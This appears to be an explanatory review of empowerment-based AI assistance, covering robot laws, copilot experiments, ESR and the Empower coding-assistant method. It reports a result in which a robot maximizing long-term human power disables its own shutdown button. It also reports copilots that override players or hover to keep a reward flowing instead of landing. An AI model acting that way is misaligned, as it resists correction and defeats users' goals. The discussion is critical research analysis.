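Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by experiment. With these weights, a loss of one bit to the player counts as much as a loss of 2.5 bits to the companion. The definition of empowerment gives no reason to prefer 2.5 to any other number. They also warn that their weights might not work in another game.

Asimov's laws avoid weights by using a strict order. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggested the same for the companion, which would put the player's empowerment first, then transfer, then its own. Salge and Polani later explained that this doesn't work because some action will almost always raise human empowerment at least slightly, so the robot would rarely consider the other two quantities.

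They also question the strict ranking of the laws. Suppose a robot must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth. Taken literally, the First Law forbids the scratch, but most people would probably accept it to prevent such a loss. Asimov's ranking also doesn't settle every conflict. In "Runaround", as Sermanet and colleagues recount, a robot told to collect a vital material from a dangerous place runs in circles because it can't reconcile obeying with protecting itself.

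### Looking further ahead

Salge and Polani begin their proposed solution by noting that if every robot were lost, people would lose everything the robots could do for them, including preventing future injuries. In their view, people build robots mainly to increase their own options. A robot that responds to people's actions extends what those people can do, but a broken robot can't.

They therefore conjecture that a robot would protect itself and respond to people without separate rewards for either, if it maximized human empowerment over a long enough horizon. Robot empowerment and transfer empowerment would be short-term substitutes for long-term human empowerment. The robot would settle trade-offs by calculating their effect on long-term human empowerment. For example, it would scratch the person because the surviving robots could prevent many worse injuries later.

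Salge and Polani neither proved nor simulated their claim about self-protection. Heitzig and Potham later proved a related result with a different measure of human power. In their model, a robot that maximizes people's long-term power usually disables a button that would destroy the robot. This supports the claim, but it also means the robot may resist a person who has a good reason to press the button.

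A long horizon may also make the robot less helpful in everyday situations. A person with enough time can get past most obstacles, like the agent in the maze, so a robot that only considered where she could be in a year would have little reason to open a door for her now. Lasting losses, such as her death or the destruction of all robots, would still affect its score. A robot meant to help over both seconds and years would probably need more than one horizon, and designers would again have to choose how to weight them.

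The horizons used in practice were short, at three steps in the room with the safety mechanism and two moves in the game. Salge and Polani say that a robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or keep someone from falling into a pit, but it would miss the value of restrictions that only help later. They compare these to environmental laws, which limit what people can do now in order to prevent long-term damage. For now, they think the method is best suited to immediate effects, such as keeping robots from obstructing people. Salge told Quanta Magazine that they hadn't yet put the model on a real robot because it was too hard to compute what both the robot and the person could do far into the future.

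When a robot is still learning how people behave, its lack of knowledge lowers its empowerment estimates in the same way as real randomness. It may therefore avoid people at first, which gives it fewer chances to learn about them. Salge and Polani suggest that such a robot would need something like the socialization that animals and children go through before anyone could be confident that it was safe.

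They don't claim that the three quantities fully account for ethical behaviour. They treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main task, and suggest that designers could use empowerment to choose among different ways of doing that task.

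## Two experiments with an assistant that cannot see the goal

Salge and Polani's maps and the dungeon companion show what a program would do to raise someone's empowerment, but not how much this helps a person with a goal. Du and colleagues measured that in 2020 in two settings where the assistant can't see the goal. In one, a simulated person tries to cross a grid with heavy blocks in the way. In the other, real people try to land a simulated spacecraft. As far as Du and colleagues knew, nobody had successfully used empowerment to assist real people before.

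Their assistant learns from the two-part reward described earlier:

R = R_original + c_emp × E_human

E_human is the estimate of the person's empowerment, c_emp is its weight, and R_original is the rest of the reward. Unlike the dungeon companion's score, this reward has no separate terms for transfer empowerment or the assistant's own empowerment.

### Blocks on a grid

The simulated person heads straight for a goal square. She can't move the blocks, but the assistant can move one to any adjacent free square. It sees where she and the blocks are and assumes she can step onto any free square next to her. A trial fails if she hasn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

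The program estimates her empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct states they end in. Du and colleagues focus on cases where the blocks trap her, either in the centre with one block on each side or in a corner with two blocks. In the centre she can only stay where she is, which gives her 0 bits over one step. With one side open she can reach two squares (1 bit), and with all four open, five (2.32 bits). The assistant therefore has a reason to free her whichever square she wants to reach.

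The experiments compare this assistant with one that infers the goal from a list of candidates. In some trials the list has only two goals, with or without the true one. In others it contains every square, so it always includes the true goal, but the assistant has many more possibilities to distinguish. An assistant that knows the goal indicates roughly the best possible result. Each figure below comes from 100 trials with randomly placed goals.

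| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.10 |
| Inference, two candidates including the goal | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Inference, two candidates without the goal | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |
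| Cheaper substitute for empowerment | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |

With a short, correct list, inference always succeeds, and from the centre the person needs 2.57 steps instead of 4.8. An assistant that only counts her options has no reason to clear the side facing her goal first. The longest list's lower average of 2.27 steps covers only the half of the trials that succeeded, because the averages leave out failed trials.

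The failures happen when the assistant is wrong or unsure about the goal and puts a block on it. The person walks up to the block and waits beside it. Since she has stopped moving, the assistant learns nothing more about where she wants to go, and the block stays there until time runs out. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would move the block, because it occupies a square next to her that she could otherwise reach. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods.

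This failure may also be partly due to the particular inference program. A person stopping beside a block and staying there is fairly strong evidence that the block is in her way. If every square is on the list, an assistant with a better model of waiting could work out that the goal is under the block. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Du and colleagues' paper, one of the four reviewers asked exactly how the inference program updates its probabilities. The 50% and 55% success rates are evidence that inference can fail badly, but a different inference program might do better on the same grid.

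Another reviewer noted that both of the paper's test settings favour empowerment, because the more states a person can reach, the more likely the goal is to be one of them. The reviewer wanted harder environments, with hazards or obstacles. On this grid, every goal is a square and the person gains from being free to move, so freeing her is unlikely to be a mistake.

### Measuring spread instead of information

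The spacecraft needed a faster calculation. Its position and speed are continuous, so two trajectories almost never end in exactly the same state, and counting distinct end states is meaningless. Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with a proxy, meaning a cheaper quantity that stands in for the intended one:

1. Start from the current state and take random actions for T steps.
2. Record the final state.
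3. Repeat this N times from the same starting point.
4. Calculate the variance of the final states, which is their average squared distance from the mean, and use it as E_human.

The proxy gives a high score to a state from which random actions lead to widely scattered places. It measures distance, while empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can reliably tell apart and bring about. Suppose an agent can reach either of two points on a line, at −1 and +1. If it reaches them equally often, the variance is 1 and its empowerment is 1 bit. Moving the points to −10 and +10 raises the variance to 100, but empowerment stays at 1 bit because the agent still has two options. Adding a third option at 0 to the original two raises empowerment to 1.58 bits but lowers the variance to two thirds, if the agent reaches all three points equally often.

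Noise is a bigger problem. If gusts of wind scatter a craft whatever its pilot does, the variance is high even though the pilot's empowerment is zero. The proxy therefore depends on noise being the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions. Noise that adds about the same spread to every state doesn't change which state scores highest, but if some places are noisier than others, the assistant may steer towards them because they are unpredictable.

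One reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper illustrated this with a wheelchair that tries to empower its user. Using a pedestrian crossing almost always gets the user to the other side of the road, while crossing through traffic could end in many different ways. A wheelchair that maximized variance might choose the route through traffic. Du and colleagues accept that uneven noise can mislead the proxy, and leave a rigorous study of the proxy's properties to later work.

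Du and colleagues compared the proxy with known empowerment values for a pendulum. Both measures were highest with the pendulum upright and fairly low when it had too little energy to swing over the top. They also tested the proxy on the grid, as the reviewers had asked (last row of the table above). It succeeded in 199 of 200 trials, but the person took 6.71 steps from the centre instead of 4.8, and 8.79 from the corner instead of 5.24. According to Du and colleagues, the proxy's errors can occasionally leave a block on the goal, as happened with inference.

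These checks support the proxy in simple settings, but one reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper thought the proxy was too different from the original definition of empowerment for the result to count as an application of it. Another objected that the paper treats results for the proxy as if they applied to empowerment in general. Later researchers replaced the proxy. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses an objective that a program learns from experience, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses the predictability of text to choose what a language assistant should write.

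### A copilot for a spacecraft

The second experiment uses Lunar Lander, a game from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. The player has to land a small craft between two flags, which move to a different place each game. The main thruster can be on or off, and the side thrusters can push left, right or not at all, so there are six possible commands. The player loses if the craft crashes, flies off the screen or takes too long. Most people find the game extremely hard because the craft responds quickly and they have to react in time.

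A copilot program receives each of the player's commands and can replace it with another, an arrangement introduced by Reddy, Dragan and Levine in 2018. Their copilot estimates how much future reward each possible command would bring, and overrides the player only when her command is worse than the best one by more than a set margin. The copilot that Du and colleagues trained receives the craft's position, speed and tilt, along with the player's last 20 commands, but no information about the flags.

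The copilot does, however, get a reward for landing between them. One reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper pointed out that the copilot can infer where the player is heading from the last 20 commands, which makes the method a mixture of goal inference and empowerment. Du and colleagues say that a copilot trained this way will implicitly try to infer the goal, but that this is very difficult. The experiment therefore compares two copilots that both get the landing reward, whereas the grid experiment compared empowerment with goal inference. One of the two copilots also gets a bonus equal to the variance of the craft's final positions over 10 random trajectories.

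Du and colleagues first tested both copilots with simulated players. They trained a pilot that could see the flags and landed 58.2% of the time without help, then handicapped it in four ways. One version gives no commands. A laggy version repeats its previous command with 85% probability, and a noisy one gives a wrong command with 30% probability. The last, called "Sensor", steers left or right according to where the flags are but never uses the main thruster.

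| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no commands | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The noisy pilot benefited most from the bonus. It did slightly worse with the ordinary copilot than with no copilot, while the copilot with the bonus more than doubled its landings. The bonus made almost no difference for the laggy pilot. With the pilot that gives no commands, the copilot landed in 9.7% of games despite having no information from the pilot about where the flags were.

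These are best-case figures, because each one comes from whichever copilot did best with that pilot. Du and colleagues also tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 for the bonus and kept the one that performed best, 0.001. This gives the copilot with the bonus some advantage, since the other had no such weight to adjust. That advantage seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as the noisy pilot's, but the smaller gains are less certain.

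### Twenty players

Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. Each played 25 practice games, then 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The order of the copilots varied between players so that neither would benefit more from the players' improvement with practice.

On average, players landed successfully in 17% of their games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one with the bonus. The standard deviations were 9 and 7 percentage points, respectively. If the copilots had been equally good, a gap this large would have been very unlikely (p < 0.0001).

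Players had a copilot in both conditions, so the 17% doesn't measure how well people play alone. An ordinary copilot may make some players worse, as it did the noisy pilot. On the project page, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues say it sometimes took too much control, overrode the player and crashed. In one example from the paper, it swung the craft left while the player was trying to go right. The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft, which gave players more time to steer. Nobody had programmed it to stabilize the craft, but a slow, upright craft can still go in many directions, so these states score well.

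Both copilots had trained for 500 games with the laggy pilot before the study and were supposed to keep learning during each player's 50 games. One reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues doubted that the copilots could learn much in so few games, and suggested comparing them with copilots that had stopped learning after the first 500. The study is good evidence that the bonus helped, but without that comparison it is weak evidence that the copilots adapted to individual players.

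Players also rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Testing seven statements at the usual 5% threshold can raise the chance of at least one false positive to about 30%, so Du and colleagues also report p-values with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

| Statement about the copilot | With bonus | Without bonus | p | Corrected p |
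|---|---|---|---|---|
| It made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| It improved my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |
| I had enough control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| It often overrode useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| It gave too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| It gave too little assistance | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
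| It got better over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |

Only the first difference is still significant after the correction. Players found the task easier with the bonus, but the study doesn't establish that they felt more in control. The averages did favor the bonus, and a study of 20 people could easily have missed a real difference. But even with the bonus, players leaned slightly towards agreeing that the copilot often overrode useful commands, with an average answer just above the neutral 4. In their comments, they described a more stable craft but less control over the left and right thrusters.

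Players also disagreed about which copilot was better. Their answers to two questions about preference and success averaged 4.9 in favour of the copilot with the bonus, with a standard deviation of 2. The most common answer was 7, so many players strongly preferred that copilot, but others must have been neutral or preferred the ordinary one.

The bonus uses random commands to estimate how far the craft could go from its current state. This estimate is the same whoever is steering, so the bonus doesn't directly measure how much control the player has. Du and colleagues call the empowerment of the human and the copilot "coupled" because both control the same lander. A copilot could therefore receive a large bonus by keeping the craft steady while ignoring all the player's commands. In this experiment, the player keeps some influence because the copilot relies on her commands to infer where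 the flags are, and overrides her only when her command is sufficiently worse than the best one.

### Hovering instead of landing

When Du and colleagues increased the weight above 0.001, the copilot focused more on keeping the craft stable. When they made it too large, the copilot tended to override the player and just hover.

This follows from the reward. Random commands send the craft to many different places when it is in the air, but near the ground more of the trajectories end in the same spot, so the variance falls. A reviewer of Du and colleagues pointed out that this gives the copilot an incentive to prevent the landing that the player wants. Calculating empowerment exactly wouldn't remove the incentive, because once the craft lands and the game ends, no command has any effect and the player's empowerment is zero.

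The bonus also builds up for as long as the game continues, while the reward for landing comes once, so the result can depend heavily on the bonus's weight. As an invented example, suppose a landing is worth 100 points and hovering has a variance of 2 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, ignoring any discount for later rewards, a weight of 0.001 makes hovering worth 2 points in total, so the copilot should land. A weight of 1 makes hovering worth 2,000 points, so the copilot should stay in the air.

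Du and colleagues could find a suitable weight because they knew that players wanted to land, and they could count the landings. The game also had the flags' positions and could reward the copilot for reaching them. Designers who don't know what an assistant's user wants can't choose a weight or reward the assistant in these ways. The grid experiment avoided this problem because the person had no goal that required her to give up her freedom to move.

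A high weight may also affect the player. One reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper suggested that people might act differently when an assistant is too aggressive, and that someone could use this setting to manipulate them. Players in the study used only a weight of 0.001, so the study provides no evidence on either point. The conference accepted the paper, calling it a good step forward, but listed the simple test environments and the assumptions about noise among its clear limitations.

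### Counting another agent's choices

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a similar idea with simulated agents. Their helper gets a reward for increasing the number of states that another agent can reach in the future, without knowing what that agent wants. As *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains, this reward takes less computation than empowerment because it depends only on the other agent's states, not its actions.

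In a deterministic world, this count ranks situations the same way empowerment does, but randomness can distort it, as it can distort the variance proxy. If wind might carry an agent to any of ten squares, all ten are reachable, but the agent can't choose between them.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helper in grids with doors and dead ends, in a foraging game and in a game of tag. It did about as well as helpers they had trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

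A helper with this reward could still get in the other agent's way. If the other agent can reach fewer states from the area beyond a hallway, the helper may have a reason to block the hallway, even though that agent might want to go through it.

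## Learning empowerment from observed behaviour

The copilot in the spacecraft game judged a state by sending random commands, so its bonus did not depend on who was steering. The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Vivek Myers, Evan Ellis and colleagues, learns from what a person does and what happens afterwards. The method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), needs no list of goals or model of how the world works, and it also changes what the assistant maximizes.

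### Influence under the person's own habits

Myers and colleagues leave out the maximum in the 2005 definition. Their effective empowerment is the mutual information between her present action and a later state when she behaves as she actually does, added up over time:

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the person's action, and s⁺ is a later state. The assistant's behaviour affects E by changing which states she reaches and what her actions do there.

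The designer chooses γ, a number between 0 and 1, instead of a fixed horizon. To pick the later state, the program steps forward through the recorded states, continuing after each step with probability γ, so the number of steps follows a geometric distribution. With γ = 0.9, the later state is ten steps ahead on average, but sometimes only one and occasionally fifty. The same γ discounts later terms in the sum. Because those terms still count, the assistant, unlike an agent that follows the greedy rule, has a reason to act now to give the person more influence later.

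Suppose a person can turn left or right, and each turn reliably leads somewhere different. The channel capacity is 1 bit. If she turns left nine times in ten, her effective empowerment over that one choice is 0.47 bits, and if she never turns right, it is zero. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment gains nothing by giving her an option she would never use. Myers and colleagues intend this, because they want her to be able to reach the states she desires, not every possible state.

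The measure also accounts for feedback, because it is based on the effect of one action, after which the person carries on as usual, reacting to what she sees.

Philippe Capdepuy distinguished potential empowerment, meaning capacity, from effective empowerment in a 2011 thesis. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a hiker in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, which shares three authors with the ESR paper. A mountain peak has high potential empowerment because many trails start there. A hiker who stays at the peak keeps this potential, while one who walks down different trails uses it, and effective empowerment measures that use. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximizes capacity at scale when states are continuous and have many dimensions, so effective empowerment is also more practical.

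### Telling real futures from random ones

Even without the maximum, calculating mutual information directly isn't feasible when a state is a picture of a game. ESR instead trains neural networks to match moments with their futures, which is easier.

The program records games between the person and the assistant and pairs moments with later states from the same game. Within a batch, each moment has one real future, and the other moments' futures serve as wrong answers. The networks turn each moment and each future into a list of numbers, called a representation. The program scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training raises the scores of real pairs relative to mismatched ones, which is why researchers call this contrastive learning.

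After enough training, the score approximates the logarithm of how many times more likely that future is after this moment than in general. ESR learns two such scores. One takes the state, the assistant's action and the person's action as inputs, while the other leaves out the person's action. Subtracting the second from the first isolates what her action contributed.

Suppose a person ends up in the pantry in 10% of recorded futures. Given her present position and what the assistant is doing, the chance is 40%. Once she turns left, it is 80%. In bits, the full score is log₂ 8 = 3, the score without her action is log₂ 4 = 2, and the difference is 1. If turning left had not changed the chance, the two scores would be equal. The difference can be negative for a single future that her action made less likely, but its true average over many futures is the mutual information, which is never below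 zero.

This difference is the assistant's reward:

r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)) · ψ(s⁺)

The functions φ, φ′ and ψ produce the representations, a_R is the assistant's action, and a_H is the person's action. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then searches for the policy that collects the most reward. The program plays more games with the new policy, retrains the representations on the results, and repeats the process.

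Unlike the variance proxy, this reward doesn't rise with noise that the person can't control, because her action doesn't help to predict the result, so the two scores match. Moving two outcomes farther apart doesn't raise it either if the networks could already distinguish them.

ESR requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues call one of the method's main limitations, and to learn by trial and error with the person present. It also assumes that the assistant and the person see the same state, which may not hold if the assistant can restrict its own observations.

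### More blocks and a shared kitchen

The first test extends the block grid from the earlier experiments. Myers and colleagues ran it with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks and compared ESR with the variance proxy, goal inference, a program that infers a reward function from behaviour, and an assistant that moves at random.

With two blocks, ESR and the variance proxy reached similar rewards, though ESR took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR did much better, while the proxy assistant did worse than the random one. Goal inference also failed on the harder grids, even though it had a model of how the world works. Myers and colleagues show these results as learning curves averaged over 20 training runs, so there is no simple success rate to compare with the earlier figures.

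A greedy version of the method, which considered only the immediate reward, did far worse than the standard version with γ = 0.9. Leaving the assistant's own action out of the representations also hurt performance, especially on the crowded grids.

The second test uses Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which the program receives an image of the kitchen as input. A simulated cook, trained to imitate recorded play, picks up ingredients and cooks them, while the assistant moves ingredients and dishes. The table shows the average game reward.

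| Kitchen layout | ESR | Reward inference | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

ESR did best in all three kitchens, but the other two methods were weak. In the cramped room, both did much worse than an assistant that moved at random, so beating them there proves little. ESR raised the reward by 21%, 40% and 32% over the random assistant, without receiving the game's score. The table doesn't include an assistant trained on that score, so it doesn't show how much of the possible improvement ESR achieved.

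In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waits for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then adds one itself, although another pot is nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the cook's lead, which suggests how the assistant helps. An assistant optimizing only for finishing a dish quickly might have gone to the fuller pot.

No real people took part in either test, so the evidence that effective empowerment works in complex settings comes entirely from simulated partners.

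### Does more influence bring more reward?

Myers and colleagues also present a theorem that connects their objective to what people want. As far as they knew, it was the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward. They represent each possible goal by a reward function, which assigns a value to every state. J is the average reward that people obtain over all these goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under four assumptions,

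√E ≤ (β / e) × J

where E is effective empowerment, β is how reliably people choose the better action, and e is about 2.718. The formula uses natural logarithms, so E is in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. In the theorem's version of E, each term also takes as given everything the person has done so far.

Rearranging the inequality shows that the average reward, J, is at least (e/β) × √E. For example, if E is 0.04 and β is 2, J is at least 0.27.

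This is a lower bound on J, so an assistant could raise E while lowering J, as long as J stays above the bound. The bound applies to the average over goals, and someone with a particular goal may do much worse. It also falls as β rises, so the same amount of empowerment guarantees less for people who choose more reliably. With the same E and a β of 20, the bound is only 0.03.

The theorem assumes that every way of dividing a fixed amount of value among the states is equally likely. Real preferences are uneven: most people care far more about whether the kitchen is on fire than about how the spoons are arranged. Ji and colleagues prove that, with uneven rewards, a state can offer an arbitrarily large amount of mutual information and almost no benefit. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that other distributions of goals would need a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want.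 But that correction requires finding out which states those are, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Every state must also be reachable from the start under some combination of behaviour by the person and the assistant. A simulation that regularly resets to a random state meets this condition. Outside simulations, some changes are permanent, such as a person's death or the loss of a file. The proof relies on the distant future settling into a pattern that doesn't depend on the present state. This fails if one mistake can determine everything that follows, so the theorem gives no guarantee about irreversible harm.

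The theorem assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × its expected reward). With two actions worth 1 and 0, someone with β = 1 takes the better one 73% of the time, and someone with β = 5 takes it more than 99% of the time. The expected rewards depend on what the assistant will do, so the theorem also assumes that people predict this correctly. Many goal-inference systems use the same model of random mistakes, and it is wrong here for the same reasons as in those systems. ESR can still train with a person who systematically misunderstands the assistant, but the theorem then doesn't link the score to her reward.

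The last assumption is a long horizon, with γ close to 1, but the theorem doesn't specify how close. The main grid experiments used γ = 0.9, so it isn't clear that the guarantee covers them even if the other assumptions hold.

The published proof also seems to have a gap. Myers and colleagues first argue that a person's action predicts the distant future only through what it reveals about her goal. They then argue that people who make random mistakes can't reveal much about their goals unless they are also getting much of what they want. For this second step, they prove that a choice among actions worth between 0 and 1 can carry at most (β/e)² nats of information. They then multiply this limit by the square of the person's expected reward, which is at most 1. This makes the limit stricter, which their earlier result doesn't justify.

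A small example shows the problem. Half of a group value one action at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. With β = 1, each person takes their preferred action 73% of the time, and their choice gives 0.11 nats of information about which half they belong to. The original limit is 0.14 nats, but the stricter one is only 0.07. The example shows that this step needs another argument, but it doesn't show that the theorem is false, because it doesn't meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

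Ji and colleagues have since proved a different bound that doesn't require random slips or a long horizon. In their setting, an agent first learns a set of skills, such as "go left" or "go right". It then receives random rewards, drawn from a bell curve in a way that treats every state alike, and uses the skill that gets the most reward. Its average reward is at least about half the mutual information, in nats, between its skill and its later state. The result holds only for discrete states, and it covers an agent using its own skills rather than an assistant helping a person.

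Ji and colleagues also show that more information doesn't always mean more reward, even in that setting. In an invented example, one starting point offers two skills, each of which always reaches its own target. Another offers three skills that each reach their target 85% of the time and otherwise end up at one of the other two. The mutual information is 1 bit for the first starting point and only 0.83 bits for the second. But if the targets' values come from a standard bell curve, the best skill's average reward is 0.56 from the first and 0.66 from the second. A wider choice can be worth more than a more reliable one, so mutual information doesn't always rank starting points as a person would.

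With continuous states, the connection between mutual information and reward can fail completely. An agent may have any number of distinguishable skills that all lead to nearly the same place. Mutual information then grows without limit as the number of skills increases, but any reward that varies smoothly with location is almost the same for every skill.

### The farthest outcome and the average one

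Myers and colleagues describe their objective geometrically. Each action leads to a distribution over later states, and these distributions are the corners of a shape. They equate mutual information with the distance from the average distribution to the farthest corner, so raising it would enlarge the shape, giving the person a wider range of possible futures. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

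In general, this equation is wrong. Mutual information is the average of the distances, weighted by how often the person takes each action. For the person who turns left nine times in ten, the distance from her average distribution is 0.15 bits for the left turn and 3.32 bits for the right. Her mutual information is therefore 0.47 bits, about a seventh of the largest distance. If she turned right once in a hundred times, the largest distance would double to 6.64 bits, but mutual information would fall to 0.08 bits.

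The equation does hold if she chooses her actions to maximize mutual information. Ji and colleagues, who define effective empowerment as an average, prove this for an agent's skills. At the optimum, every skill in use is equally far from the average distribution, so the average distance equals the largest. With two reliable turns, she takes each half the time, and both are at a distance of 1 bit. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm approaches the same kind of balance as it calculates capacity.

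The error doesn't affect ESR's calculations, because the contrastive scores estimate the average. But it makes the objective look more like capacity than it is. An assistant can raise the average by opening up new possibilities or by leading the person to divide her choices more evenly among those she already had.

### A person who has made up her mind

Someone who always does the same thing in a given state, like the person who never turns right, is at the other extreme. Her effective empowerment in that state is zero, no matter how many options she has.

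For example, a woman might use a lift with buttons for four floors but always go to the third. If the lift breaks down, her empowerment, measured as channel capacity, falls from 2 bits to zero, so an assistant that maximizes channel capacity has a reason to repair it. Her effective empowerment from pressing the button is zero whether the lift works or not, because she always presses the same one. An assistant that maximized only effective empowerment would have no reason to repair the lift, even though she uses it every day.

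Myers and colleagues avoid this result in their theorem by averaging over goals. Suppose the building has four equally common kinds of visitor, and each kind always goes to a different floor. The assistant doesn't know which kind has just walked in. When the lift works, the button a visitor presses gives 2 bits of information about where she will end up. When the lift is broken, the button gives none. The assistant therefore again has a reason to repair the lift, even though each visitor has already decided where to go.

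*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* shows that, in general, the information people's actions carry into what follows is the sum of what the course of events reveals about their goals and what their actions still contribute once the goal is known. When people pursue their goals without any randomness, the second part is zero, so all the influence the measure detects is information about which goal they have.

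The same work includes simulations that suggest how much averaging helps. They cover 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes. Each outcome is equally likely to be the person's goal, and she always takes the action most likely to reach it. Her actions carried 0.50 bits of information on average, compared with a capacity of 0.59 bits. The simulations grouped the situations into sets of 50, and in 58% of the sets the situation with the highest capacity was also the one where her actions carried the most information. Averaging therefore recovers most of the capacity under these conditions, but the two measures often rank different situations highest. These conditions favour averaging, because every outcome is a possible goal.

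Averaging over goals only works if the assistant learns from people with different goals, or from one person whose goals vary. The published algorithm takes a single human policy as its input and has no variable for the goal. If it learned from one person with settled habits, as a household robot might, there would be no variation in goals to average over.

The theorem's version of the measure has a further limit because it takes the person's past behaviour as given. Once the visitor's actions have revealed which floor she wants, her later actions add nothing to the measure. If visitors never act at random and have four possible goals, the terms for the whole visit add up to at most 2 bits, however much help the visitors still need. The algorithm uses only the current state, so whether it has the same limit depends on how much of the past that state contains.

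Random behaviour, by contrast, raises effective empowerment. Someone who can't decide which floor she wants, or who presses buttons to see what happens, has more of it than someone on her way to a meeting. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* describes maximizing this kind of information as the opposite of pursuing a goal. None of the ESR experiments varied how firmly the simulated person had settled on a goal, so they don't show how often this would distort an assistant's behaviour.

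Later researchers have nevertheless adopted the measure. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures effective empowerment for bystanders as well as for the person being helped, and finds that helping that person can reduce a bystander's empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses the fact that predictable actions carry little information. If a language model can predict what a person is about to type, typing it gives her little influence over the result, so the assistant writes that part and leaves the less predictable decisions to her.

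## Language assistants that leave decisions to the user

Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that is mostly right. The programmer accepts it, then spends time fixing the part that rests on a wrong guess about what she wanted. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues, describes a way to train an assistant to stop before it has to guess. Unlike ESR, the method, called Empower, doesn't need a person present during training. It needs only finished text, without user ratings. The assistant doesn't ask the programmer what she wants, because questions would interrupt her work.

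### Where to stop

The state is the program text so far. The assistant suggests more text, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and then types something herself. Ellis and colleagues make each training example by picking a random point in a finished program and training the assistant to produce what comes next. They assume the programmer would have accepted this text, since she wrote it. They must then decide how much of it the assistant should learn to write.

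A language model makes this decision. It gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the cumulative likelihood of a whole stretch of text. Empower keeps the longest stretch, i tokens long, for which

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

where η is a threshold that the designers choose. This is the same as requiring a cumulative likelihood above 2^(−η). The training example ends there, so the assistant learns to stop at such points.

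In an invented example, a program so far ends in `for i in`, and the programmer then writes `range(n):` and, on the next line, `if grid[r`.

| Next token | Probability, given the text before it | Cumulative likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| `n` | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| `):` | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| `if` | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| `grid` | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| `[` | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| `r` | 0.40 | 0.04 |

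With η = 0.32, the cumulative likelihood must stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to write `range(n):` and leaves the programmer to decide what happens inside the loop. With η = 4, the threshold is 0.0625, so the assistant also learns to write `if grid[`.

Small uncertainties add up under this rule. If every token had a probability of 0.98, no single token would be much of a decision, but the stretch would still end after 10 tokens with η = 0.32 and after 137 with η = 4. A suggestion can therefore end where the programmer has no particular decision to make.

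### The link to empowerment

Ellis and colleagues connect this rule to effective empowerment, which here is the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later text. It can't exceed the entropy of the token itself:

I(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

If her next token is easy to predict, the right-hand side is small, so the left-hand side must be small too.

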